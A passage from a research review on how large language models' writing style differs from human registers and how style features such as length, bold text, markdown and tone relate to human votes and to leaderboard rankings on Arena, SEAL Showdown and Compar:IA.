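Base models tend not to follow instructions, so Nieth and colleagues tested only tuned models: Apertus 70B, two sizes each of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and two Llama models. They chose five registers with human texts from before ChatGPT's release: recorded conversations, introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow instructions, stories from an online forum and BBC news. Each prompt described the situation behind one human text. Prompts for conversations gave details such as the speakers' ages, jobs, relationship, location and topics, while prompts for news reports gave a one-sentence summary.

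The researchers compared human and generated texts with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Each text becomes a point in a space with 67 dimensions, one per feature. A function *k* gives the similarity of two points *x* and *y*, which is 1 if they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. In its usual form,

*k*(*x*, *y*) = e^(−distance² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Nieth and colleagues set it to the median distance between texts. They then calculated

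MMD² = mean *k*(human, human) + mean *k*(model, model) − 2 × mean *k*(human, model)

If people and the model write alike, the average similarity is the same between two human texts, two model texts, or one of each, and the three terms of MMD² cancel. Suppose instead that these averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. The measure also detects a model that matches the human average on every feature but writes all its texts the same way, or combines features in ways people don't, which a comparison of averages would miss.

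Two samples of human text never match exactly, so the researchers set a baseline by repeatedly drawing pairs of separate human samples and calculating the same distance, which was about 0.0025. In every register, every model's text was further from the human text than this baseline. Relative to the baseline, the distances were much larger for conversation than for wikiHow. A logistic regression on the 67 features told generated conversations from real ones with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for wikiHow articles.

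All seven models wrote conversations that were less involved than the real ones. They also used more pied piping, as in "the friend with whom I went", which is rare in speech. But the human texts were transcripts of real speech, and a novelist writing a conversation would also leave out most of the false starts and repetition. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference between speech and written dialogue. Comparing the models' conversations with dialogue by human playwrights would show how much.

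Which model came closest depended on the register, although Apertus and the two Qwen models were usually among the closest. Larger models were again not reliably closer. In four registers, all but conversation, the models' texts also tended to vary less than the human ones. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts Generated by Humans* (2025) likewise found more variation among human texts, and its results suggest that the output of newer models is becoming more homogeneous.

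### When different registers come out alike

People write college essays and encyclopedia entries quite differently. Dentella and colleagues compared 50 human texts of each kind with texts by ChatGPT-3.5 on the same topics. Besides the function-word analysis, they ran a factor analysis of 20 common grammatical features and kept three dimensions, which explained about half of the variance.

On their first dimension, information density, human essays were far less dense than human Wikipedia entries, but ChatGPT's essays and entries both resembled Wikipedia. ChatGPT also varied less than people on the third dimension, narrative. The second dimension contrasted adverbs and passives with nominalisations and coordinated phrases, and it separated ChatGPT from human authors in both registers. Earlier multi-dimensional analyses seldom found such a contrast. It could emerge from this factor analysis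 because half the texts came from ChatGPT, so the dimension may describe one old model better than chat models in general.

Berber Sardinha reports a similar study with Shimazumi, which compared 500 sample texts from English-language textbooks with counterparts written by ChatGPT-3.5. The texts covered 16 registers, including letters, reviews and reports. The main dimension ran from persuasion and personal opinion to analysis and technical information. ChatGPT's texts were more impersonal in nearly every register, and in some registers they fell on the opposite side of the dimension from the textbook texts. Its version of one informal letter begins, "Zoos have always sparked a controversial debate among conservationists". Textbook authors sometimes exaggerate a register's features to teach them, so the gap between ChatGPT and ordinary letter writers might be smaller.

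*Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026) compared 100 human-written and 100 generated texts, covering journal articles and textbooks in biology and history. ChatGPT imitated journal articles moderately well, but its biology textbooks often had the dense, technical style of articles, where human authors simplify for students. An informational style is appropriate in academic prose, but ChatGPT used too much of it for textbook readers.

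Berber Sardinha calls the underlying problem "register deficit", a limited awareness of how registers differ. It results in "register metamorphosis", in which a text looks like one register on the surface but has the grammar of another, as when a letter reads like a report. He attributes this to pre-training, because models learn from huge collections of text that don't label each document's purpose or audience and that contain very little of some registers, such as personal letters.

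The success of base models counts against part of this explanation. They learn from the same unlabelled text, yet they continue human texts in many registers with fairly small shifts, so they must have learned a good deal about how each register is written. But a model can continue a letter to a friend without knowing that such letters call for contractions, because the sample already contains them. Base models might lack the link between situation and style that Berber Sardinha describes, or they might have it and lose the use of it in post-training. Nobody in these studies gave base models descriptions of situations, so the results can't show which possibility is right.

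Berber Sardinha describes a second study, done with Delfino, that compared 2,000 human song lyrics with 2,000 generated ones. It applied factor analysis to words instead of grammar and found that the models turned the historical conflicts of rap into general stories of virtue. This difference is mostly one of substance, because it concerns what the lyrics are about.

### How much the prompt and settings matter

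Milička and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The prompt shifted English texts of every kind by a large and fairly uniform amount. With it, GPT-3.5 resembled GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than it resembled itself with a short prompt. Some of what users recognise as a model's style may therefore come from the company's instructions.

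Small changes in prompt wording can matter too. When Dentella and colleagues asked ChatGPT to "write a college argumentative essay" or "a Wikipedia article", the essays and articles differed clearly on the main function-word component. When they asked it to pretend to be a college student writing a 1,000-word essay, its essays were indistinguishable from its encyclopedia pages on that component. With either prompt, the two registers differed less than they did in the human texts.

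Prompts affected rankings less. Nieth and colleagues tried five versions of their conversation prompt. The distances changed, but the models stayed in the same order, and the correlations between versions were at least 0.985. Adding examples of human writing usually helped only a little, except with the smaller Llama model. Examples brought its stories and news much closer to human texts, but more than one example made its conversations worse.

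Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, had no systematic effect in the study by Milička and colleagues. Most models had similar profiles at temperature 0, where they always choose the most likely token, and at 1. One of the exceptions was the text-completing version of GPT-3.5, which was very close to human writing at 1 but ranked second to last at 0.

### Whether models of one family write alike

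Nieth and colleagues found that models of the same family have similar styles, even when one is several times larger. The random forest also confused different sizes of the same model, which supports this finding. By contrast, Milička and colleagues found that models from the same company usually did not group together, and that Claude models were mixed with GPT and Gemini models.

The word "family" may cover different things in these studies. Gemma 3 12B and 27B are two sizes from one release, tuned in much the same way. The GPT models in the Czech study range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, and OpenAI probably changed its post-training several times between them. The random forest results fit this explanation, since the classifier confused the two tuned Llama models with each other much more often than it confused either with its own base model.

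The method could also matter, because Milička and colleagues grouped models by their shifts on six dimensions, whereas the other two studies used 66 or 67 separate features. Two models can get the same score on a dimension in different ways, one by using more nouns and the other by using fewer pronouns. The AI-written texts in the Czech study are public, so someone could group the same models by individual features and check whether the families reappear.

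### Which shifts recur

The table lists the grammatical habits with the most support. "All models" means all the chat models in that study.

| Feature | Compared with people | Evidence | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominalisations | more | all models in Reinhart and colleagues and Nieth and colleagues; ChatGPT-3.5 in Dentella and colleagues | Qwen's stories |
| Present participial clauses | more | all models in Reinhart and colleagues and Nieth and colleagues | Qwen's stories |
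| Coordinated phrases | more | all models in Reinhart and colleagues; ChatGPT-3.5 in Dentella and colleagues | in Nieth and colleagues, consistent only in academic writing |
| Attributive adjectives | more | all models in Nieth and colleagues; ChatGPT-3.5 in Dentella and colleagues | Qwen's stories |
| Word length | longer | all models in Nieth and colleagues | none |
| Past tense | less | all models in Nieth and colleagues; ChatGPT-3.5 in Dentella and colleagues | stories by Llama 8B and Gemma 12B |

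These habits make prose denser and less involved. They appear both when models continue a text and when they write from a description, so they probably don't result from one kind of prompt. Chat models may also share a tendency to use fewer passives. GPT-4o used agentless passives about half as often as people, and ChatGPT-3.5 also avoided passives, which fits the move away from abstract information on dimension 5.

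Other differences depend on the model. Both GPT-4o models joined clauses with "and" less often than people and used more downtoners such as "barely", while all the Llama 3 models did the reverse. Others depend on the register. The models in the study by Nieth and colleagues used ordinary nouns more often than people did in conversation, stories and instructions, but less often in academic writing. All of them except Apertus wrote more narrative academic prose than the human authors did, while ChatGPT-3.5's essays and encyclopedia entries were less narrative than people's. The clearest result for persuasion is that human wikiHow articles and stories tended to score higher than the models' versions.

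The direction of the main shift is well supported for chat models up to 2025. Its size in current models is uncertain, because post-training has changed and larger or newer models in these studies were not reliably closer to human writing.

A habit that all chat models share cannot explain why voters prefer one model to another. If two models overuse nominalisations equally, neither gains an advantage over the other. The dimensions that best separate chat models from people may therefore not separate chat models from each other well.

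## Finding the main axes of variation among assistant answers

Biber's dimensions can show which human registers a chatbot's writing resembles. *Evaluating chatbot authenticity*, for example, compared about 290,000 words from a ChatGPT-powered bot with the British National Corpus 2014 and found the bot's language closer to written than spoken genres. But the dimensions omit much of what distinguishes assistants, such as formatting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models differ in how often they use six elements of markdown, the plain-text symbols that produce headings, bullets and bold type. ChatGPT often gave detailed explanations with complex formatting, while Claude kept to the key points.

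### Designing an analysis for chat answers

Researchers could find the axes on which assistants differ by sending the same prompts to many models and fitting a new factor analysis to the answers. If 50 models each answer 500 prompts twice, the 50,000 answers are plenty for estimating how 100 features correlate, though 50 is a small number of models. Each prompt also needs a task label, such as coding, personal advice or fiction, so that researchers can check whether an axis appears in every task.

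The feature list would contain Biber's 67 features and several others that matter in chat.

| Addition | Examples | Gap in Biber's list |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | headings, bullets, bold type, tables, code blocks | not counted |
| Emoji | faces, ticks, rockets | not counted |
| Hedges | "I'm not certain", "it depends" | covers a few words and set phrases, such as "almost" |
| Second-person address | "you" meaning this user, commands, praise for the question | counts every "you" alike |
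| Offers of help | "Would you like me to draft it?" | not counted |
| Refusal formulas | "I can't help with that" | not counted |

Many of these features are rare. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 256,634 answers from Arena in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. Of these, 11% contained emoji, 6% a table and 4% a link. Answers had 13 bold phrases on average, with a standard deviation of 27, and at least a tenth had none. With ordinary z-scores, a few heavily formatted answers would dominate the correlations. Recording rare features as present or absent, and taking logarithms of the counts of common ones, would reduce this problem.

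Refusals need separate treatment because refusing changes the substance of an answer. They are also short and similar to each other, so they could produce a factor of their own. Running the analysis with and without them would show whether they do.

The next step is to separate variation between prompts from variation between models. Coding questions get answers with code blocks and few uses of "you", while questions about a break-up get the opposite. A factor analysis of all the answers together would find an axis running from code to "you" even if every model wrote identically. Each feature's rate in an answer is a sum of several parts:

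rate = overall mean + prompt effect + model effect + interaction + sampling noise

The interaction is what a particular model does on a particular prompt beyond its usual habits. Suppose two models plan a holiday and write a letter of condolence, with these invented rates of bullets per 1,000 words:

| | Holiday | Condolence | Average difference from prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | +7.5 |
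| Model B | 20 | 0 | −7.5 |
| Prompt mean | 30 | 5 | |

Subtracting each prompt's mean leaves model A at +10 and +5. Its model effect is the average, +7.5, and the remaining +2.5 and −2.5 are interaction or noise, which can only be separated with repeated answers to the same prompt. The factor analysis would then use the differences from the prompt means, so that each axis describes how answers to the same prompt differ.

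A test of whether a feature belongs to the model is also useful. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, apply three such tests to records of AI agents at work. They split each model's runs on a task in half and require the two halves to agree, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.7. They then require models to keep roughly the same order from one task to another, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. Finally, at least 10% of the feature's remaining variance must lie between models:

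ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

These tests are better suited to describing models than to studying votes. A voter sees one answer, so a feature that varies widely within every model can still decide the vote. Researchers studying votes should therefore keep features that fail the last test.

Parallel analysis can determine how many factors to keep. It compares each eigenvalue with those from random data of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce. Zhao and colleagues prefer it to keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, a rule that tends to keep too many.

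As a last check, researchers would fit the axes to some developers' models and apply them to other developers' models. The same features should still rise and fall together in the new models, and the scores should still separate those models from one another. Splitting by developer matters because testing axes fitted to GPT-4o on GPT-4o Mini would be too easy.

### The nearest published work

A literature search in December 2026 found no published study that extracts axes from feature counts in many models' chat answers and links those axes to preference labels. Several studies do part of this.

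Fradkin and colleagues relate 128,317 Arena votes to 13 features, judged accuracy and a separate effect for each of 105 models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) relates formatting, length and vocabulary to about 137,000 votes on a French voting site, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates features of answers to ratings while holding prompt and model fixed. All three studies estimate a separate association for each feature. If bullets, headings and bold type usually occur together, such estimates can divide a shared effect among them almost arbitrarily, which is one reason to look for the main axes of variation.

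The closest thing to a set of axes is a by-product of a personalisation benchmark. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had a language model score 10,000 answers on 112 traits, such as "terse", "playful" and "hedged". They dropped 24 traits on which most answers got similar scores and ran a rotated principal component analysis on the other 88. Parallel analysis supported 12 components, which explained 61.9% of the variance. The largest ran from emotional neutrality to appeals to emotion. The next three were elaborateness, casualness and prescriptiveness (how directive an answer is).

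The size of these components depends partly on the list of traits. "Dry", "stoic" and "clinical" are near-synonyms, so they would form a large component in almost any collection. Spohn and colleagues also pooled the answers without removing differences between prompts, so emotional neutrality may partly reflect whether a question was about spreadsheets or grief. Heavy formatting averaged only 2.07 on the ten-point scale and tended to occur with prescriptive, step-by-step advice. It might form its own axis in a collection with more markdown.

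*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) connected axes to votes, but it used language models to both propose and score the axes. GPT-4o read pairs of answers from two models and suggested differences, such as "formal to friendly". Two other models then judged which answer in each pair was further along each axis. *VibeCheck* discarded axes on which the judges barely agreed or the two models barely differed, then asked for new axes to explain the pairs that the existing ones had misclassified. On Arena conversations, the final axes correctly predicted which model wrote an answer 80% of the time and which answer was preferred 61% of the time.

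Llama 3 used more humor, typographic emphasis and examples than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which commented more on ethics and limitations. Some of these are differences in substance, since an extra example adds content. The axes describe particular pairs of models, and another pair might need different ones.

Other researchers choose their axes in advance. *RMGAP* (2026) draws on Biber's work to define formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence, while *EVALUESTEER* uses verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Such lists are convenient for generating test answers, but the axes may overlap. In *RMGAP*, for example, the length of the generated answers varied with both conciseness and structural coherence.

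### Prompting for one style changes others

*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether styles are independent by checking if asking a model for one style changes others. It used 13 style words that recur in research on chatbots, including "friendly", "professional", "expert" and "empathetic". Eight models answered the same messages with a neutral prompt and with a request for each style. Each model had a target length for each message, based on its own neutral answers, so that longer replies would not distort the comparison. A judge then compared a styled answer with a neutral one and chose which showed more of a given style.

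If asking for one style had no effect on another, the styled answer would win 50% of comparisons on that other style. Across all pairs of different styles, the win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. This average includes unsurprising effects, such as a request for "caring" making an answer more empathetic, but similarity between the style words explained only about 13% of the variation in win rates. In everyday conversation, asking for "friendly" made the answers of six of the eight models significantly less professional. Llama 3.1 8B's friendly answers won only 37.6% of 500 comparisons on professionalism.

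The styles formed two clusters. Asking for any one of "expert", "professional", "informative" or "helpful" tended to strengthen the other three, and the same was true of "friendly", "polite", "engaging" and "empathetic". This suggests that a factor analysis would find a few broad axes instead of 13 separate ones. But a single language model judged all the main comparisons, so the clusters may partly reflect how that model applies these words. Counting contractions, greetings and technical terms in the same answers would show how much of each cluster appears in the wording itself.

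Cho and colleagues also tried to undo the side effects with further prompts, changes to the model's internal activity and two kinds of fine-tuning. These methods often restored the affected style but commonly weakened the requested one. The same words can affect both styles. For example, "Hey, great question!" makes a reply friendlier and less professional, and deleting it reverses both changes.

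### Personas inside the model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for axes in activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each. For every role that a model played well enough, they averaged the model's activations over the words of its answers in that role, then ran a principal component analysis on the averages.

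Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance among roles. The first component was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other, near the models' default assistant persona. Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average role to the default persona the Assistant Axis.

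Of the three models, only Gemma 2 had a public base version that the researchers could compare. They had the base model read the chat model's answers, and the resulting components were nearly identical to the chat model's. This shows that the base model represents the differences between personas in much the same way, but not that it would write like an assistant.

A persona in activations differs from a style in text, because one persona can write either a list or a paragraph, and two personas can give different advice in similar prose. On 18,777 ordinary chat answers, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably contains information about content and syntax, and much of what register analysis counts is syntax.

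The main persona axis may also be a poor way to compare assistants. It separates assistants from characters such as ghosts, but ordinary answers from most assistants would lie near the same end. Each model has its own activations, so scores on the axis, unlike bullets per 1,000 words, can't be compared directly between Llama and Gemma. Still, personas do affect prose. The models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style when the researchers pushed them far from the assistant end.

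### How agents write

Zhao and colleagues come closest to the statistical design described above, although they study agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They sampled 27,803 runs from 345,667 records, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task. They measured the agents' actions and the percentage of the agents' words in categories such as pronouns, negations and positive emotion. After adjusting for the task and the software that ran the agent, they found that 79 of 318 features passed their three tests.

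They ran separate factor analyses for actions and language. The two factors for actions were planning and deliberation. The four for language explained 71% of the variance among models:

- "Talkative" separates full sentences from terse notes full of numbers and long technical terms. It measures the form of sentences, not length.
- "Responsible" contrasts "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" with "I" and "actually".
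- "Energetic" marks models that narrate their own checking, as in "Great, I can see".
- "Absolutist" marks frequent use of "not", "never" and "always".

Newer models scored lower on "responsible" (a correlation of −0.68 with release date) and "energetic" (−0.53). The factors were mostly stable when the researchers left out one task at a time, though "absolutist" was the least stable.

This is good evidence that models have recurring habits of language, but the habits may differ in chat. The texts include the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. The researchers also removed code and markup before counting, so no formatting axis could appear. The language factors come from averages for 80 models on 48 features, which is fewer than two observations per feature and far below the recommended five.

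### How prose comes to resemble markdown

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human comparisons, the preferred answers had more markdown overall. They were also longer, by 8.7% on general prompts and 19.4% on coding prompts. A model trained on such data could learn to use more markdown even if the annotators preferred those answers for other reasons.

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) argues that markdown also affects how models use em dashes in plain prose. Base models are trained on enormous amounts of markdown, where dashes mark boundaries between items and sections. Freeburg hypothesizes that models learn to separate ideas with dashes, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit. An instruction to avoid markdown removes bullets but may leave em dashes, because they are also ordinary punctuation.

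To test this, Freeburg asked 12 chat models for 1,000-word essays, with and without an instruction to write plain paragraphs. The instruction removed all markdown except for a little in Claude Haiku 3.5. Its effect on em dashes varied:

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
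| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12, so a high rate doesn't prove that a model wrote the text. When Freeburg banned em dashes in a second run, GPT-4.1 still averaged 3.86.

The experiment shows large differences between developers' models, probably from post-training, but it gives little support to the hypothesis that their em dashes come from markdown. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced only four em dashes in 8,186 words, and its chat version produced none. The chat version also used less markdown. Models might instead use em dashes because raters like them, or because they picked them up from nineteenth-century books. Freeburg acknowledges that the markdown hypothesis is hard to refute, since it can explain a high rate as amplification and a low one as suppression.

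Markdown and em dashes may belong to different axes in a factor analysis. In Freeburg's essays without the instruction, their rates correlate at about 0.57 across the 12 models, just short of statistical significance. Claude Opus 4.6 used many em dashes and little markdown, while GPT-4o Mini used more markdown than em dashes.

### Adapting to the user's English

People often adjust their language to the person they are talking to. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tested whether chat models do the same, using 287 requests written in Standard American English and in six other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish. They measured adaptation with a ratio:

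convergence = difference between the replies / difference between the requests

Each difference is how much more often the variety's features appear in its own version than in the Standard American version. If British spellings are 90 percentage points more common in the British requests and 9 points more common in the replies, convergence is 9/90, or 0.1. Phrases copied from the request don't count.

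The researchers followed ten families of open models through each stage of training. In OLMo 2 7B, convergence on British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged, at 0.060. Convergence on African American English was only 0.022 in the base model and fell to nearly zero. The model could still use African American English when asked, producing its features at 57% of their rate in authentic text.

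Replies in Standard English can hide differences in what training rewards. Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety of English and one in Standard English, and measured how DPO changed the probability of each. After adjusting for length and for how likely each reply already was, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families. They chose this analysis after registering their plans, and the registered analysis found an effect in the same direction in nine families but clearly above zero in only two. Post-training probably didn't create this ordering of varieties, because the base models already adapted more to prestigious ones.

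Adaptation can't be an axis of variation among single answers, because it depends on how a model's answers change with the user's language. Two models could have the same average style even if only one adapts to its users. Detecting the difference requires giving each model the same request in at least two language varieties.

### Candidate axes

The table combines these findings into a provisional list. "Supported" means an analysis of chat answers found the axis and other work on chat also gives evidence for it. "Partial" means the evidence comes from one analysis, from agents, or from differences in separate features. No axis has yet passed the full set of checks, and several may turn out to be the same. For example, friendliness and addressing the user may form one axis if friendly answers also address the user more.

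| Candidate axis | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and casual v. neutral and professional | three components in Spohn and colleagues; clusters in Cho and colleagues; friendliness in Dunlap and colleagues | supported, perhaps as several axes |
| Elaborate v. terse | second component in Spohn and colleagues | partial; includes substance |
| Hedged v. confident | a component in Spohn and colleagues | partial; includes substance |
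| Step-by-step guidance v. explanation | a component in Spohn and colleagues | partial; may reflect the prompts |
| Formatted document v. plain prose | models differ in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* and Freeburg | partial; a single axis is conjecture |
| Involving the user v. reporting | "responsible" in Zhao and colleagues; "collaborative" in Spohn and colleagues | partial |
| Full sentences v. notes | "talkative" in Zhao and colleagues | partial for agents; conjecture for chat |
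| Refusals, disclaimers and moral language | differences between three models in Dunlap and colleagues | conjecture as an axis |
| Prose with many em dashes | differences between models in Freeburg | conjecture as an axis |

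## Testing whether style predicts human votes

Most evidence on style and votes comes from style control, which adds measured differences between two answers to the Bradley-Terry regression. In the ordinary model, the log odds of A beating B equal the difference between their strengths, *a* − *b*. Style control adds a term for each feature:

log odds of A beating B = *a* − *b* + *g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + …

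Each *d* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length. Each *g* is that feature's coefficient, which is the same for every model and prompt. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the coefficients together. If longer answers tend to win no matter which model wrote them, length gets a positive coefficient, and models that usually write long answers get lower strengths than they would without the style features.

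In the egg example, model A answered in lists, model B answered in prose, and A won 75 of 100 votes, a lead of 1.10 in log odds. If A always used lists and B never did, their votes alone couldn't show how much of that lead came from the lists. Estimating the coefficient for lists requires answers in which models depart from their usual style. Suppose A also answers 100 questions in prose and wins 55 of those votes, a lead of 0.20. The regression would then put A's lead at 0.20 and the coefficient for using a list at 0.90. But A might use prose mainly for answers with less content, so the 0.90 could include a difference in content.

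The analyst also has to decide how to measure *d*. Li and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers by their total:

*d* = (*x*A − *x*B) / (*x*A + *x*B)

If A has 520 tokens and B has 500, *d* is 20/1,020, or 0.02. If A has 40 and B has 20, *d* is 20/60, or 0.33. Dividing the difference by the sum suits length, because readers would hardly notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer but would notice a short one doubling. It suits headings less well, because when B has no headings, *d* is 1 whether A has one or twenty. When neither answer has a heading, the formula gives 0/0, and the analyst has to set *d* to zero.

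### How Arena and Scale AI adjusted their rankings

Li and colleagues published Arena's first style-controlled ranking on 28 August 2024 in a blog post (LMSYS, 2024). They wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than users' anecdotes suggested it should. They controlled for length in tokens and for the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Length had by far the largest coefficient. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

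The new ranking pleased people who already thought Arena underrated Claude, but the expectations that motivated an adjustment can't also be evidence that it works.

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbot's side of each conversation into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. When LMArena adjusted its rankings for emoji and tone, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

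Those win rates don't account for which model wrote each answer. If strong models also happen to be cheerful, cheerful answers will win for other reasons. In Arena's regression, which controls for model strength, positive tone still had a strong advantage, but the regression didn't include a measure of accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues controlled for judged accuracy as well as for the model and other features of style, and estimated that a positive tone raises a 50% chance of winning to only about 51%. They used a different classifier with fewer classes, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but some of the apparent advantage of cheerful answers may come from their content.

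Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes cast in a more natural setting. People chat with a model of their choice in Scale's app, which occasionally asks them to compare its next answer with another model's. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time, with ties not counted as wins. The report's regression controls for length, the number of markdown elements, loading time, and whether the user was already talking to the model.

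Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought. But longer reasoning may also produce better answers, and controlling for loading time would then remove some real quality from a model's rating. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, while controlling for all three features put it third.

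Other models' ranks also depended on which style features Scale controlled for. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first when Scale controlled for markdown but fell to fourth when it controlled for length. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for markdown but was ninth again when it controlled for all the features. Scale does not share the votes behind its rankings, so other researchers can't try different features.

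### What Arena does by default

Arena's text ranking is probably style-controlled by default, although the evidence is indirect. In its *FAQ*, Arena says it uses style control and chose the Bradley-Terry model partly because it is easy to add features to. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena decided in August 2025 to show its search leaderboard without style control by default, because style had different effects there. That exception makes sense only if style control was already the default elsewhere. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti later complained that Arena's public table of style-controlled text scores was missing a model in the live top ten, and Arena's staff treated the gap as an error.

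Arena now uses the same regression to correct for more than style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had answered earlier in the chat, so Arena added a feature for each bias. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena also introduced automatic evaluations in July 2026, using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. These evaluations may reproduce users' tastes in style.

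### The French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* tests a broader set of features than the leaderboards do. It uses votes from Compar:IA, a public arena that the French government launched in October 2024. The researchers kept 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties, and rated the 116 models with at least 100 votes each. Some users kept chatting after they voted, so the researchers measured only the text on the screen at the time of the vote.

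They added five formatting features to the regression, first one at a time and then together. Finally, they added length and several measures of language, including readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. For each feature, the table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it exceeds its rival by one standard deviation of the differences between paired answers.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
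|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The last column covers the 127,092 votes with every measurement. In that column, the figure for lists is too small to distinguish from zero.

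A percentage increase in the odds of winning a vote produces a smaller increase in the chance of winning it. When two answers are evenly matched, each has a 50% chance. Raising the odds by 11.0% raises that chance to 1.11/2.11, or 52.6%, and the 16.8% increase for vocabulary variety raises it to 53.9%. A difference of one standard deviation in either feature would therefore change the result of about three or four in every hundred such votes.

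The coefficients shrink from left to right because the features occur together. Suppose bold really added 0.10 to the log odds and headings added 0.06, and the two correlated at 0.7. A regression on bold alone would give it a coefficient of about 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.06, or 0.14, because answers with more bold also tend to have more headings. With both in the regression, the split of the shared part between them is unstable, so most of the individual formatting coefficients are unreliable. The coefficient for bold was more reliable than the others, and it was positive in all 14 subjects examined separately.

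Vocabulary variety is nearly independent of length here because the researchers calculated it in a moving window of 50 tokens. Its coefficient stayed positive when they used another formula (+12.7%) and when they left out words with capital letters to exclude most names (+13.3%). However, vocabulary variety may reflect substance rather than style. An answer that names six specific remedies has more varied vocabulary than one that repeats "see a doctor", and it also contains more information.

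An average over all votes can hide opposite patterns. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests, which helps explain why their overall coefficient was near zero. The researchers sorted requests by keywords and didn't check how accurate the sorting was, so these figures are only suggestive.

Differences between models account for much of the raw pattern. When the analysis did not include a strength for each model, the figures for bold and vocabulary variety were 29.1% and 32.3%, two or three times as high. Models that use a lot of bold and varied words tend to win, but partly for reasons that the style features don't capture.

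The advantage of bold was much smaller in longer conversations. With all features included, it fell from 15.8% after one user message to 3.1% after two or more, while the advantage of vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Bold might matter less once voters have seen how the models handle a follow-up question. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or read more carefully. Only 11% of votes came after more than one message.

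Controlling for formatting alone barely changed the ratings overall (the old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.985), but Mistral Large fell from third place to 24th. When the controls also included length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. But length and language did little to help predict individual votes. A regression with model strengths and formatting predicted the winner in 63.5% of votes, and adding length and all the language measures raised this to 64.2%. Both figures were measured on the same votes that the researchers used to fit the regressions.

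A small improvement in predicting votes can accompany large changes in rank because many models have similar ratings. If twenty models are within a few points of each other, a slight but consistent penalty for bold text is enough to move one of them past all the others.

### Whether adjusted rankings are more accurate

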